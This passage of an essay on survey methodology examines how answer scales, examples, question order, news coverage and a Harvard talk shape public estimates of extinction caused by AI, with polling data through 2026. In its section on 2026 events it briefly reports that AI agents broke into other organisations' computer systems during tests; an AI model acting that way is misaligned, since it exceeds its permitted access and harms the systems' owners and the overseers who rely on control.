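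To separate the format from the examples, a researcher could ask new respondents only once and assign them at random to one of six versions:

| Answer format | No examples | Common events | Rare events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | Question only | "A die lands on five: 17%" | "Dying from lightning: 0.0003%" |
| 1 in X | Question only | "A die lands on five: 1 in 6" | "Dying from lightning: 1 in 300,000" |

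Comparing the two groups without examples would isolate the effect of the odds format. Within each row, the difference in estimates between the groups shown common events and rare events would show how much the examples shift people's answers. A commenter on the announcement proposed a smaller test with only two of these groups, one shown rare events in percentages and the other common events in odds. If the first group gave lower estimates, examples would matter more than the format. But this test couldn't measure the size of either effect or show whether people copy an example more readily when it uses the format they have to answer in.

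An institute employee, replying in a personal capacity, wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team, and guessed that it would be smaller among experts, most of whom had already formed careful opinions. The guess fits the idea that people without an existing opinion form one from whatever the questionnaire provides. As of the 2024 interview with Karger, the institute had not repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters.

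Examples may also make estimates more accurate. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that an American would die of a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000, reasoning that stings probably kill more people. The right answer was about 1 in 50,000. Her unaided guess was in odds and was at least 20 times too low, so a low answer in odds is not necessarily a better one. She could use the lightning figure because she knew something about allergies, but it is much less clear what a respondent should infer about AI from lightning deaths.

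### Open percentages

An open percentage is the easiest numerical scale to explain, and it produces answers that anyone can average and compare. Its typical error is rounding. People favour 0, 1, 5 and multiples of ten, and few use decimals. Someone who thinks the chance is 1 in 10,000 has to type 0.01, which looks odd next to a percentage sign, so she may well type 0, which means the event is impossible, or 1, which is a hundred times too high.

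The institute's public sample shows traces of this. Its median for extinction caused by AI was 0.001% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. Moving the deadline from 2030 to 2050 multiplied the median by 1,000, while moving it another 50 years only doubled it. Some respondents surely thought AI would not be capable of much by 2030. But we would also expect such a jump if many people have only two ways to express a small chance, "practically nothing" and 1%, and switch from one to the other at some point. Percentages don't prevent small answers, though, since at least half the sample wrote 0.001% or less for 2030 without comparisons to lightning or presidents to guide them.

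### Odds and frequencies

The "1 in X" format has the opposite limitation, because it makes high probabilities hard to express. If X must be a whole number, respondents can't choose anything between 1 in 2 and 1 in 1, so someone who thinks extinction is 70% likely can't say so. Even 40% is awkward, since it equals 1 in 2.5. People who think the risk is tiny can answer easily, because writing 1 in 10 million instead of 1 in 10 takes only a few extra zeros.

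The size of the denominator also confuses people. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers comparing a 1 in 500 chance with a 1 in 700 chance may think the second is greater because 700 is the larger number. A respondent who makes this mistake will type a large X in "1 in X" to express a large risk, and the pollster will record a low estimate. This could account for some of the very low estimates in the institute's follow-up, though nobody can tell how many. The pollster can check for this mistake by repeating the answer to her in another form ("You answered 1 in 10,000, which is 0.01%, or much less likely than a coin landing on heads ten times in a row") and letting her correct it.

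Frequencies such as "5 out of 100" use a fixed denominator, which avoids that confusion, but the format can also affect people's judgments. In 2000, Paul Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor published experiments in which forensic psychologists and psychiatrists read case summaries of psychiatric patients and judged how likely each was to harm someone after leaving hospital. The clinicians gave lower estimates on average when they answered in frequencies than when they answered in probabilities. Yet they considered a patient with a given likelihood of harming someone more dangerous when that likelihood was expressed as a frequency.

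Slovic and his colleagues told clinicians about a patient, Mr Jones. Of those who read that 20 out of every 100 patients like him would commit an act of violence, 41% refused to discharge him. Only 21% refused when they read that patients like him had a 20% chance of doing so. The researchers thought that frequencies made readers picture the violent patients, whereas a percentage stayed abstract. For AI extinction, a frequency would have to count possible futures ("in 5 of 100 futures"), and it is unclear whether non-specialists picture those as vividly as 20 violent patients.

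*Managing Expert Disagreement for the Policy Process and Beyond* (2022) notes that it is still unclear which format, if any, communicates risk best. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* suggests using frequencies for chances below 1%, where percentages need decimals, and using more than one format where misunderstanding is likely. Most of this advice concerns people who read probabilities, and it may not hold for people who have to estimate them.

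### Words instead of numbers

Verbal categories require no arithmetic and work well on the telephone, but each respondent has to decide what the words mean. POLITICO's pollster, for example, offered "moderate risk" and "significant risk", and one person may use "moderate" for 5% and another for 40%. The lowest category usually covers everything from impossible to perhaps one chance in 20, so the scale is least precise where estimates of extinction risk are most concentrated.

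Rethink Priorities' 2023 surveys asked about extinction from AI in both words and percentages, but with different deadlines. In words, 66% called it "not at all likely" in the next 10 years, and 46% in the next 50. The June question asked for a percentage chance by 2100, 77 years away, and the median answer was 15%. The longer deadline can explain most of the contrast between the 66% and the 15%. With 46% in the lowest category for the next 50 years, the median respondent was a little above it, and 15% is a reasonable translation of "only slightly likely". A fair comparison of words and numbers would use the same deadline for both and assign a random half of the sample to each format.

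### Scales that enlarge the low end

On a 20-centimetre slider from 0% to 100%, everything below 1% takes up two millimetres. A respondent could not mark the difference between 1 in 200 and 1 in 20,000, even if she had one in mind. This might matter for policy because, according to Morris, some advocates of the precautionary principle argue that if forecasters cannot tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, regulators should treat the smaller figure as the larger one. Regulators would then act as if a catastrophe were 1,000 times more likely than forecasters said.

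Steven Woloshin and colleagues published a scale for small chances in 2000. It looks like an ordinary scale from 0% to 100%, but a drawing of a magnifying glass at the bottom enlarges the range between 0% and 1%, so people can mark 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Jürgen Maurer tried a simpler method in 2011. They asked people for their chance of catching swine flu and of dying from it if they did. Anyone who answered between 0% and 1% on an ordinary scale then got a second question with more options in that range, which left fewer people at exactly 0%. The revised answers also predicted people's attitudes and reported behaviour better than the original ones, which suggests that some of the extra precision was real.

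For AI extinction, the second question could read:

> You answered 1% or less. Which of these is closest to what you think?
>
> 1 in 100; 1 in 1,000; 1 in 10,000; 1 in 1 million; less than 1 in 1 million; it cannot happen

Stan Pinsent, commenting on Morris's post, suggested a similar procedure in which every respondent first chooses an order of magnitude, such as "between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000", and then narrows the answer down. He also thought that people who believe in a chance of 0.000001% are much more likely to say 0.001% than the reverse, because hardly anyone thinks about numbers that small. If he is right, even a scale that includes very small probabilities will produce estimates that are higher than what respondents believe.

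Enlarging the low end of the scale can itself lower people's estimates, because they treat the options as information. In a German experiment that Norbert Schwarz and colleagues published in 1985, 16% of respondents reported watching more than two and a half hours of television a day when most of the options were below that figure, and 38% did when most were above it. They seem to have assumed that the middle of the scale described the average viewer. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor found the same effect with probabilities: clinicians judged patients less likely to be violent when the scale had more options among the small probabilities, and instruction in making such judgements did not remove the effect.

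The effect of a scale's range is clearest on a logarithmic slider, which gives each power of ten the same length. On a slider from 1 in 1 million to certainty, the middle is at 1 in 1,000. If the pollster extends the lower end to 1 in 1 trillion, the middle moves to 1 in 1 million. Respondents who leave the marker near the middle because they have no idea will then lower the median a thousandfold without having changed their minds. The two-step method is less affected because it shows the small options only to people who have already given a small answer.

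Morris also mentions asking people whether extinction is more or less likely than some familiar risk, which they can answer without numbers. The pollster can repeat the question with other familiar risks until she has placed someone's estimate between two of them, although the first risk she names may anchor their answers.

### When 50% means "I don't know"

Some people who answer 50% mean only that they don't know, perhaps because "fifty-fifty" can mean that in ordinary speech. In their 1999 paper *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?*, Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued that researchers who average such answers are treating an admission of ignorance as a strong belief.

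Answers of 50% that mean "I don't know" distort the mean most for improbable events. Suppose 80% of respondents give extinction an average probability of 10%, and the other 20% say 50% because they have no idea. The mean is then 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18%. If the event were a coin toss and the first group averaged 50%, the second group would not change the mean.

A pollster can look for these answers in the distribution. If 3% of people say 40%, 2% say 60% and 18% say 50%, very few of the people at 50% can have arrived there by weighing the evidence. A bump by itself doesn't identify which of them did, however, since 50% is also a round number. Asking about several deadlines helps. Somebody who gives 50% for 2030, 2100 and 2500 is either sure that the danger will be over by 2030 or is not using the scale as a scale. The most direct method is a follow-up question to everyone who answers 50%:

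> Do you think extinction and survival are about equally likely, or are you unsure what the chances are?

Some researchers ask people separately how confident they are in their estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard whose median estimate of existential risk from AI, if development continued unimpeded, was 50% before the event. The researchers also asked about confidence, so they could in principle check whether people who answered 50% were less sure than the rest. But a confidence scale from 0% to 100% also has a midpoint. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked American adults how confident they were in their forecasts about AI, and the median answer was 52%.

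Once the pollster has identified the people who mean "I don't know", she should report them as a separate group. Dropping them without saying so would make the public look better informed than it is, and replacing their answers with the average of the others would invent opinions for them. Offering an explicit "don't know" option from the start would catch many of them, but would also attract people who have a view and don't want to think about it.

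### A probability for a year or a year for a probability

A pollster can fix the year and ask for the probability ("How likely is it by 2050?"), or fix the probability and ask for the year ("By what year will there be a 50% chance?"). If a person's beliefs are coherent, their answers to both questions lie on the same curve of probability rising over time. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), based on an expert survey associated with the project AI Impacts, reports that machine learning researchers did not treat the two questions as equivalent in any of their predictions, and that forecasting researchers had seen such differences before.

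The gap has persisted. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), researchers given fixed years put a 50% chance of human-level AI 34 years away, while those given fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, found timelines 57% shorter with fixed probabilities. The form of the question was the only significant predictor in a model that also included respondents' demographics. A list of 10%, 50% and 90% may suggest that the event is certain to happen and only its date is in doubt. None of these surveys can show which form is more accurate, because human-level AI as they defined it has no agreed arrival date to compare the answers with.

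Those respondents were experts, but Dreksler and colleagues put both forms to the public in May 2024, when they asked 825 American adults about AI systems with subjective experience, meaning the ability to perceive and feel. That topic is about as far from everyday knowledge as AI catastrophe is.

| Fixed year: median probability | Fixed probability: median year |
|---|---|
| At the time of the survey: 5% | 10% chance: 2030 |
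| By 2034: 30% | 50% chance: 2050 |
| By 2100: 60% | 90% chance: 2075 |

People who got fixed probabilities seem to have expected such systems much sooner. Their median year for a 90% chance was 2075, whereas the other group put the chance at only 60% by 2100. Dreksler and colleagues then fitted a continuous curve to each person's three answers and found no statistically significant difference between the two forms in the year the curves passed 50% (p = 0.88). That test covers only the 50% point, though, and the raw answers differ most at high probabilities.

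The missing option "never" probably explains much of that. In a separate question, the median respondent gave a 25% chance that AI will never have subjective experience. Someone with that view can't give any year a probability above 75%, so no year is a correct answer to the question about 90%. At least half of the public sample was in this position. Some of them apparently chose remote dates instead, since the mean year for a 90% chance was 2282, two centuries after the median. Dreksler and colleagues warn that the lack of a "never" option may have made the forecasts earlier and less reliable.

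Asking for years has one clear advantage, which is that it better identifies good forecasters. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) had 1,147 people recruited online forecast quantities such as the exchange rate between the dollar and the rouble. In one format, participants divided 100% among given ranges of values. In the other, which is like asking for years, they named the values that matched given probabilities. The correlation between a person's accuracy in the first survey and in the last was 0.58 when participants named values and 0.26 when they assigned probabilities.

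Some participants misunderstood that format, however, and gave values that fell where they should have risen. Zhu and colleagues also used a different scoring rule for each format, which may account for part of the gap. An exchange rate always has a value on a given day, but extinction may never happen, so anyone who thinks extinction from AI has less than a 10% chance of ever happening cannot name a year by which the chance reaches 10%, 50% or 90%. Judging by the institute's median of 2% by 2100, that could be most of the public.

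### What the average hides

Suppose ten people estimate the probability of extinction from AI and answer 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 5, 10, 50, 50 and 90%. The median, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, is 3%. The mean is 20.8%, and the most common answer is 1%. A newspaper could truthfully report any of these as what people think, though the mean is more than 20 times the most common answer.

The mean and the median are also sensitive to different errors. If both people who answered 50% meant "I don't know" and the pollster excludes them, the mean falls to 13.5% and the median to 1%. If instead the three people who answered 1% had rounded up from 0.001%, correcting their answers lowers the mean by only 0.3 points, to 20.5%. More precise answers at the low end therefore barely change the mean, which depends mainly on the few high estimates.

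Answers to Rethink Priorities' June 2023 poll were lopsided in the same way, with a mode of about 1%, a median of 15% and a mean of 26%. The mean depends more on how many people gave very high answers than on the view of a typical adult. Without the share who answered exactly 50%, a reader can't tell how much of the mean reflects fear and how much reflects ignorance.

The median of 15% is also more than seven times the 2% from the institute's public sample, although both groups gave percentages for extinction caused by AI by 2100. The shared scale doesn't make the surveys comparable, because Rethink Priorities estimated the views of all American adults, while the institute surveyed college graduates in 2022, before extinction from AI had become a common subject in the news.

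A median can also be unstable when answers form two clusters with little between them. If 49% of a sample gives practically zero and 51% gives 1% or more, the median is about 1%. If the share giving practically zero rises to 51%, the median falls to almost nothing. This may be why Greenberg's two samples had such different medians for an identically worded question.

The same caution applies to the figure of 1 in 30 million that opened this comparison of formats, because it is a median and the mean could be much higher. If just one person in ten still answered 10% after reading the examples, the mean would be at least 1%, or 300,000 times the median. An economist who compared means might find that the change of format made far less difference than the medians suggest.

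Forecasters sometimes use the geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few high answers. But a single answer of zero makes the whole mean zero, so the analyst has to replace zeros with a small positive number. Replacing the two zeros among the ten answers with 0.1% gives a geometric mean of 3.2%, while replacing them with 0.0001% gives 0.8%, so this choice affects the result more than most respondents' answers do.

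The remedy is to publish the distribution. Pollsters can show its shape in a line or two by giving the median, the mean, and the shares of respondents who answered zero, more than zero but less than 1%, exactly 50%, and more than 50%.

### What speaks for each scale

An open percentage is the best default for a figure that others will compare or use in calculations, provided that respondents can enter decimals and are told they can. Follow-up questions for answers of 1% or less and for answers of exactly 50% address its two main weaknesses, and most respondents will see at most one of these questions.

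Odds are worth using when a study concerns dangers that everyone agrees are rare, such as an asteroid impact. The format works poorly for high probabilities, which is a serious problem for questions about AI, where sincere answers range from zero to near certainty. A pollster who adds reference examples should include everything from common to very rare events and print the examples next to the result, because readers can't interpret "1 in 30 million" without knowing what respondents had just read.

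Verbal categories suit pollsters tracking opinion over time with the same question. A rise in the share of people who say "very likely" is informative even if nobody knows what percentage they mean, as long as people keep using the phrase the same way. Magnified and two-step scales suit researchers who need to distinguish people who think extinction is impossible from those who think it is very improbable. These two groups may respond quite differently to new evidence.

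Questions that ask for a year suit events that most respondents expect to happen eventually, such as the arrival of a technology, and they need "never" among the answers. For extinction, it is better to fix the year and ask how likely extinction is by then. A pollster can check how much the scale matters by having a random part of the sample answer on a different one. If the two medians are 4% and 6%, readers can take either as a rough guide. But if they are as far apart as 4% and 1 in a million, the choice of scale has affected the figure more than respondents' beliefs about AI have.

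## Question order, news coverage and persuasion before the question

Most people form their estimates on the spot, so anything they read or hear just beforehand can affect them, such as an earlier item in the questionnaire, a week of alarming headlines or an hour-long public lecture. The question itself can also have an effect, since some respondents have never considered that AI might kill everyone until a pollster asks how likely it is.

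### When asking suggests the answer

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in an AI Impacts survey on the future of AI, partly because he thought that asking about extinction promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. He also objected that some of the questions told researchers to assume that somebody will eventually build a machine better than humans at every task. AI Impacts had invited about 20,000 researchers, and half of the 2,778 who took part gave a probability of at least 5% that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power.

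Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, did take part but later regretted it, complaining that the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. One question can't satisfy both critics, because naming a mechanism would suggest even more to respondents. Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers believe existential risk is a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. That is a good reason to ask, but it leaves open how much asking changes the answers.

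Suggestion probably affects non-specialists more than AI researchers, most of whom have heard many times that AI could cause human extinction. The Existential Risk Observatory, which tracks public awareness of this risk, found that when it asked people directly for a probability of extinction, many gave a number, sometimes a high one, even if they did not see AI as an existential risk.

It therefore prefers a question that doesn't mention AI. Since December 2022 it has asked Americans to list three events, from most to least probable, that could cause human extinction in the next 100 years. Anyone who lists AI, robots or computers counts as aware of the risk, but "technology" is too vague to count. The share counted as aware was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey.

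With 300 respondents, the 24% has a margin of error of about five points, and the rise since April 2024 is too large to be due to chance alone. But the respondents came from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, and they may follow technology news more closely than other Americans. The Observatory's author calls the method rough, says that some participants don't take the questions seriously, and trusts the upward trend more than the 24%.

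Whether someone lists AI among their top three extinction risks is also weak evidence of how probable they think it is. A person who gives AI a 5% chance of causing extinction will leave it out if she gives nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic 6% each. Someone who gives AI a one-in-a-million chance will include it if everything else seems even less likely to her. When commenters raised this problem, the author replied that it probably has little effect, because hardly anyone seriously worries about three other extinction risks.

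A British survey gives some reason to doubt that reply. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to list the three things most likely to lead to human extinction in the next 100 years, and nearly all filled in all three spaces. Some answers may have been guesses, but they still took up spaces that could have gone to AI. Voters for Reform, a right-wing party, were the most likely to mention AI, although the party's manifesto had not raised the subject. The researchers suggested that these voters may have had more room for AI on their lists because they mentioned climate change less often.

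The researchers compared their results with a 2023 YouGov poll of the British public, in which people chose up to three causes from a list.

| Cause of extinction | Unprompted, 2024 | Chosen from a list, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear war or weapons | 42% | 55% |
| A pandemic | 37% | 29% |
| An asteroid or other cosmic event | 25% | 20% |
| AI or robots | 9% | 17% |

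YouGov's respondents chose only about two causes each on average, which should have lowered most of the percentages in its column. But AI's percentage was almost twice as high when people could see it on a list. Rethink Priorities offered two explanations. People may not think of AI unprompted but find it plausible once they see it, or they may think of it but not mention it for fear of looking silly. In the first case the unprompted question measures what comes to mind, and in the second embarrassment also affects the answers. Under either explanation, 9% is not the share of people who would consider extinction from AI likely if asked.

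In the United States, the comparison is reversed, with the Observatory's 24% higher than the 16% who picked robots or AI from YouGov's list in August 2025. A list that includes AI can hardly make people forget it, so differences in the samples, dates and number of causes people named must matter more here than the prompt.

### What earlier items bring to mind

An earlier question can change a later answer in several ways. It may remind people of a fact, a fear or a principle. For example, a question about AI weapons may make them think of war, and Americans became more willing to let communist reporters into the country after a question about American reporters in Russia. An earlier question may also change what people think the later one means. Someone who has just rated ten particular harms may assume that a question about the end of humanity concerns something else, and leave those harms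 out of their answer.

YouGov's *AI* (2026), the spring survey of 1,099 adults, found that 45% were concerned that AI would end the human race. That question was the last of 30. Respondents had already chosen words for their feelings about AI from a list that included "scared", then rated their concern about ten possible harms, and later considered whether AI systems would become conscious. The question immediately before the one on extinction asked whether they would rather trust military leaders or AI systems with decisions about deadly force. The questionnaire also contained 55 questions that YouGov did not report, so readers can't tell what else respondents had been thinking about.

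All this may not have raised the 45%. Earlier questions also asked whether AI would be good at diagnosing illness and writing comedy, and people who had just decided that AI can't write comedy may have found it hard to imagine AI conquering the world.

The survey contains a small accidental experiment. YouGov chose each respondent's ten harms at random from a list of 15, so about two thirds of respondents rated "the creation of harmful weapons" before the extinction question and one third did not. Anyone with the individual answers could compare the two groups. With about 730 people in one and 370 in the other, the margin of error on the difference would be more than six points, so only a large effect would be detectable. The comparison also can't show how rating any harms first affected the answers, because every respondent rated ten.

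In April 2023, YouGov moved a question about a pause in AI development to after the extinction questions. Concern stayed at 46%, but YouGov changed other things at the same time. To measure the effect of order properly, a pollster could ask 1,000 people the extinction question before any other item on AI, and ask another 1,000 the same question after the list of harms.

### Five headlines

The best evidence on news coverage comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich. They tested the complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from harms that AI already causes. They ran three experiments on Prolific, in February, May and June 2024, with 10,800 people in total, of whom 1,500 were British and the rest American.

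In each experiment, one group read five headlines about existential risks, each with a short opening text. Another read five about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening texts in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style.

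The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm. On a scale from 1 to 5, ratings rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. A rise of 0.25 is equivalent to one reader in four moving up one step and the rest not changing their rating. The third experiment also used a scale from 1 to 10, where ratings rose by 0.31 points. That is about 3% of the scale's range, compared with 6% on the shorter scale, and the rise was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. The effect of headlines may therefore also depend on the response format.

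The experiments gave little support to the complaint that existential headlines distract people from immediate harms. In the first experiment, existential headlines slightly raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms as well. In the second, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale, which would fit the complaint, but the result narrowly missed significance after the correction. In the third and largest experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and could easily have been due to chance. People considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones whatever they had read.

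None of these ratings is a probability, so nobody could convert even a clear rise in them into percentage points. For the capability question, people rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a harm, but a person can be sure that AI is capable of a harm and still doubt that it will ever happen. Hoes and Gilardi recognised that this wording might mix likelihood with impact, so in the later experiments they asked separately how likely each outcome was within the next ten years. For existential outcomes, the article's text reports the headlines' effect on the capability ratings but not on the likelihood ratings.

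In the experiments, capability ratings rose after people read five headlines about catastrophe. The ratings should have fallen if most readers had found the headlines absurd, so the result is evidence against the claim that talk of extinction makes people dismiss the risk. The result is an average, so some readers may have become more sceptical. It also concerns existential risk in general, so it doesn't show how a story about nanotechnology would affect people's estimates.

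### An hour of argument at Harvard

A lecture allows far more persuasion than five headlines. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on why he expects sufficiently advanced AI to threaten human extinction. Harvard physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Audience members answered the same anonymous questions on their phones before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 89 of about 180 attendees completed both surveys.

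The main question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power if companies develop it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% before the event to 70% afterwards, which makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the researchers used the middle of each range as the estimate, so the median could only move in jumps. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people chose a higher range after the event, six chose a lower one, and 54 chose the same one.

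People who knew less about the subject moved more.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One more person had heard nothing about the arguments before. The apparent fall in the experts' estimates comes from two people, so it is no evidence that the talk made experts less worried. The evidence for the overall pattern is much stronger. The four groups started with similar estimates, so the newcomers weren't simply catching up with people who already believed in the danger.

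However, the organisers asked about familiarity only after the event. Someone who had considered herself well informed before the talk may have decided afterwards that she had known only a little, because the talk surprised her. Some of the people who changed their estimates most would then have rated themselves less familiar because they had changed.

The audience was also very unlike the public. They had chosen to spend an evening on Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and before Soares spoke, 93% of them already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Half of the audience did not complete both surveys, and those who found the talk unconvincing may have been less likely to complete the second.

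More importantly, there was no control group. People who see the same question again after an hour of arguments about extinction can guess what answer the speaker hopes for. The anonymous format reduces the pressure to give that answer but doesn't remove it. If a similar audience also raised its estimates after a lecture on another subject, the arguments would explain little of the change at Harvard. Soares and Kestin, the speaker and his questioner, were also reporting on the effect of their own event. They discuss most of these weaknesses, but a study by an independent team with a control group would be more convincing.

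The event shows that an estimate taken after a persuasive talk can differ from one taken an hour earlier. Nobody asked the audience again a month later, so the event doesn't show how long the difference lasts.

### The same question from 2023 to 2026

Researchers usually repeat a question in identical words to find out whether opinion has changed. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that long-run comparable data on attitudes to AI are rare and that most surveys provide only a snapshot. Extinction is one of the few subjects with a usable series. YouGov (2023) asked Americans how concerned they were about the possibility that AI would cause the end of the human race on Earth, and has since repeated the question. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a survey from late 2024 with very similar wording, and YouGov (2025) gives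 two later results.

| Date | Respondents | Very or somewhat concerned | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% | YouGov |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% | YouGov |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% | MarketingProfs |
| March 2025 | US adults | 37% | YouGov |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% | YouGov |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% | YouGov |

Concern fell by about ten points between spring 2023 and the end of 2024, and had returned to roughly its old level by spring 2026. Differences of two or three points between the smaller surveys are too small to interpret, because each survey has a margin of error of about four points. A newspaper would have reported a surge if it had compared only March 2025 with April 2026, and no change if it had compared only April 2023 with April 2026.

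The question's position changed between polls, although its wording stayed the same. In the first poll it followed only two other questions about AI, whereas in April 2026 it came at the end of a long questionnaire on the subject. Question order could account for part of the change between any two polls.

YouGov's measure of concern was about the same in April 2026 as three years earlier, but the share of respondents to the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys who named AI without a prompt doubled from 12% in April 2023 to 24% in the latest survey. The samples are too different for a firm conclusion. If both results are roughly right, AI now comes to mind more readily when people think about extinction, but the share who are concerned has not grown.

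### Did the events of 2026 change opinion?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. In September, current and former Anthropic employees warned that AI could kill everyone, and the company's chief executive called for a slowdown. According to The Blaze, POLITICO's pollster was conducting its survey as these warnings made headlines, and CBS News polled Americans later the same week. Both polls found widespread worry, but a poll taken that week can't show whether opinion changed unless the pollster had asked the same question earlier.

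That month, YouGov repeated its question about the end of the human race. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern had risen since 2023 from 42% to 61% among liberals but had barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. If liberals make up about three in ten adults, their increase alone would add nearly six points to the national figure.

Much of this rise may have come before the warnings. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) reports a survey from June, before most of that summer and autumn's incidents and warnings. In it, 63% of liberal Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 45% in 2023. That 18-point rise is almost the same as the 19-point rise among YouGov's liberals, but the match may be a coincidence because Pew's question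 was not about extinction. Still, the survey shows that liberals had already become much more uneasy about AI in general.

Pew also found that 52% of all adults were more concerned than excited in both 2023 and 2026, because opposite changes in the two parties cancelled out. The share rose from 46% to 56% among Democrats and fell from 59% to 49% among Republicans.

Other questions give mixed results. When Quinnipiac University Poll asked whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives, the balance of answers in September was almost the same as in March. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a poll for *The Economist*, taken on 18–21 September, in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. In *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*,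 YouGov also reported growing worry after a week of warnings. These results don't necessarily contradict Quinnipiac's, since someone who reads about rogue agents may come to think the risks more serious without expecting AI to make her own daily life worse.

A panel, which questions the same people repeatedly, gives a better basis for such comparisons. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* topline report (2026) describes two surveys of American adults, in February and March and from 16 June to 19 July, with 1,241 people taking part in both. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over ten years went from 41.9% to 39.5%, well within the margin of error. Over the same four months, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%. Respondents' opinions can therefore change quickly, but their general view of AI hadn't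 changed by mid-July. Asking the same people the same question in the autumn would give a much better idea of how the later events affected their views.

### Salience or learning

If concern does rise after an AI agent breaks out of a test, the incident may have become salient, as when seeing an overturned car makes a driver nervous for the next few miles, or people may have learned something new about AI. A rise caused by salience is little evidence about the danger, but one caused by learning may be entirely reasonable.

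Consider a respondent who isn't sure whether companies can keep AI agents under control. She thinks there is a 20% chance that they can't, and in that case she puts the probability of extinction at 20%. If they can, she puts it at 1%. Her overall estimate is

0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 1% = 4.8%.

She then reads that agents have broken into a company's computers. She thinks such an incident had a 60% chance of happening by now if companies can't control their agents, and a 20% chance if they can. Her probability that they can't should rise to

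(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 0.43,

and her estimate of extinction to 0.43 × 20% + 0.57 × 1%, or about 9%. It has nearly doubled, and she has made no mistake. If she now reads nine more articles about the same incident and they contain nothing new, her estimate should stay at 9%. If it rises with every article, the coverage is affecting her and not the evidence.

Warnings by employees are harder to classify. A listener who believes employees know more than she does can reasonably raise her estimate when they speak out. But if they are repeating earlier warnings, she has mostly learned that journalists have become more interested.

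Newcomers moved more than experts at Harvard, but that pattern can't distinguish salience from learning. Newcomers have more to learn from an argument and are also less likely to have had it in mind beforehand, so both explanations predict the same result. Comparing people who know AI well with people who don't doesn't help either. In April 2023, YouGov found that 63% of frequent users of AI tools were concerned that AI would end humanity, against 37% of those who never used them. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey of summer 2026, only 29% of heavy users expected AI's impact on the country to be negative, against 54% of non-users. The questions differ, and so do the kinds of people who used AI in each year, so neither result shows how experience with AI affects people's views.

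A later survey can better distinguish salience from learning, because salience should fade once the headlines stop, while what people have learned should last longer. Two months after an incident, a pollster could repeat the question and give a random half of the sample a one-sentence reminder of what happened. If both halves give similar estimates, and these are higher than before the incident, people have probably learned something. If only the reminded half gives higher estimates, the earlier rise was probably due to salience. Some people will first hear of the incident from the reminder, so the pollster should ask afterwards whether respondents already knew about it.

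Discussing *The Argument*'s poll, Jain compared the possible effect of an AI crisis to that of the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights in the United States. Polls had shown beforehand that ending it would be unpopular, but not how badly this would hurt Republicans. The low importance voters give AI today is therefore a poor guide to what they will do after a disaster, even if their estimates of its probability hardly change.

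### Where to put the question

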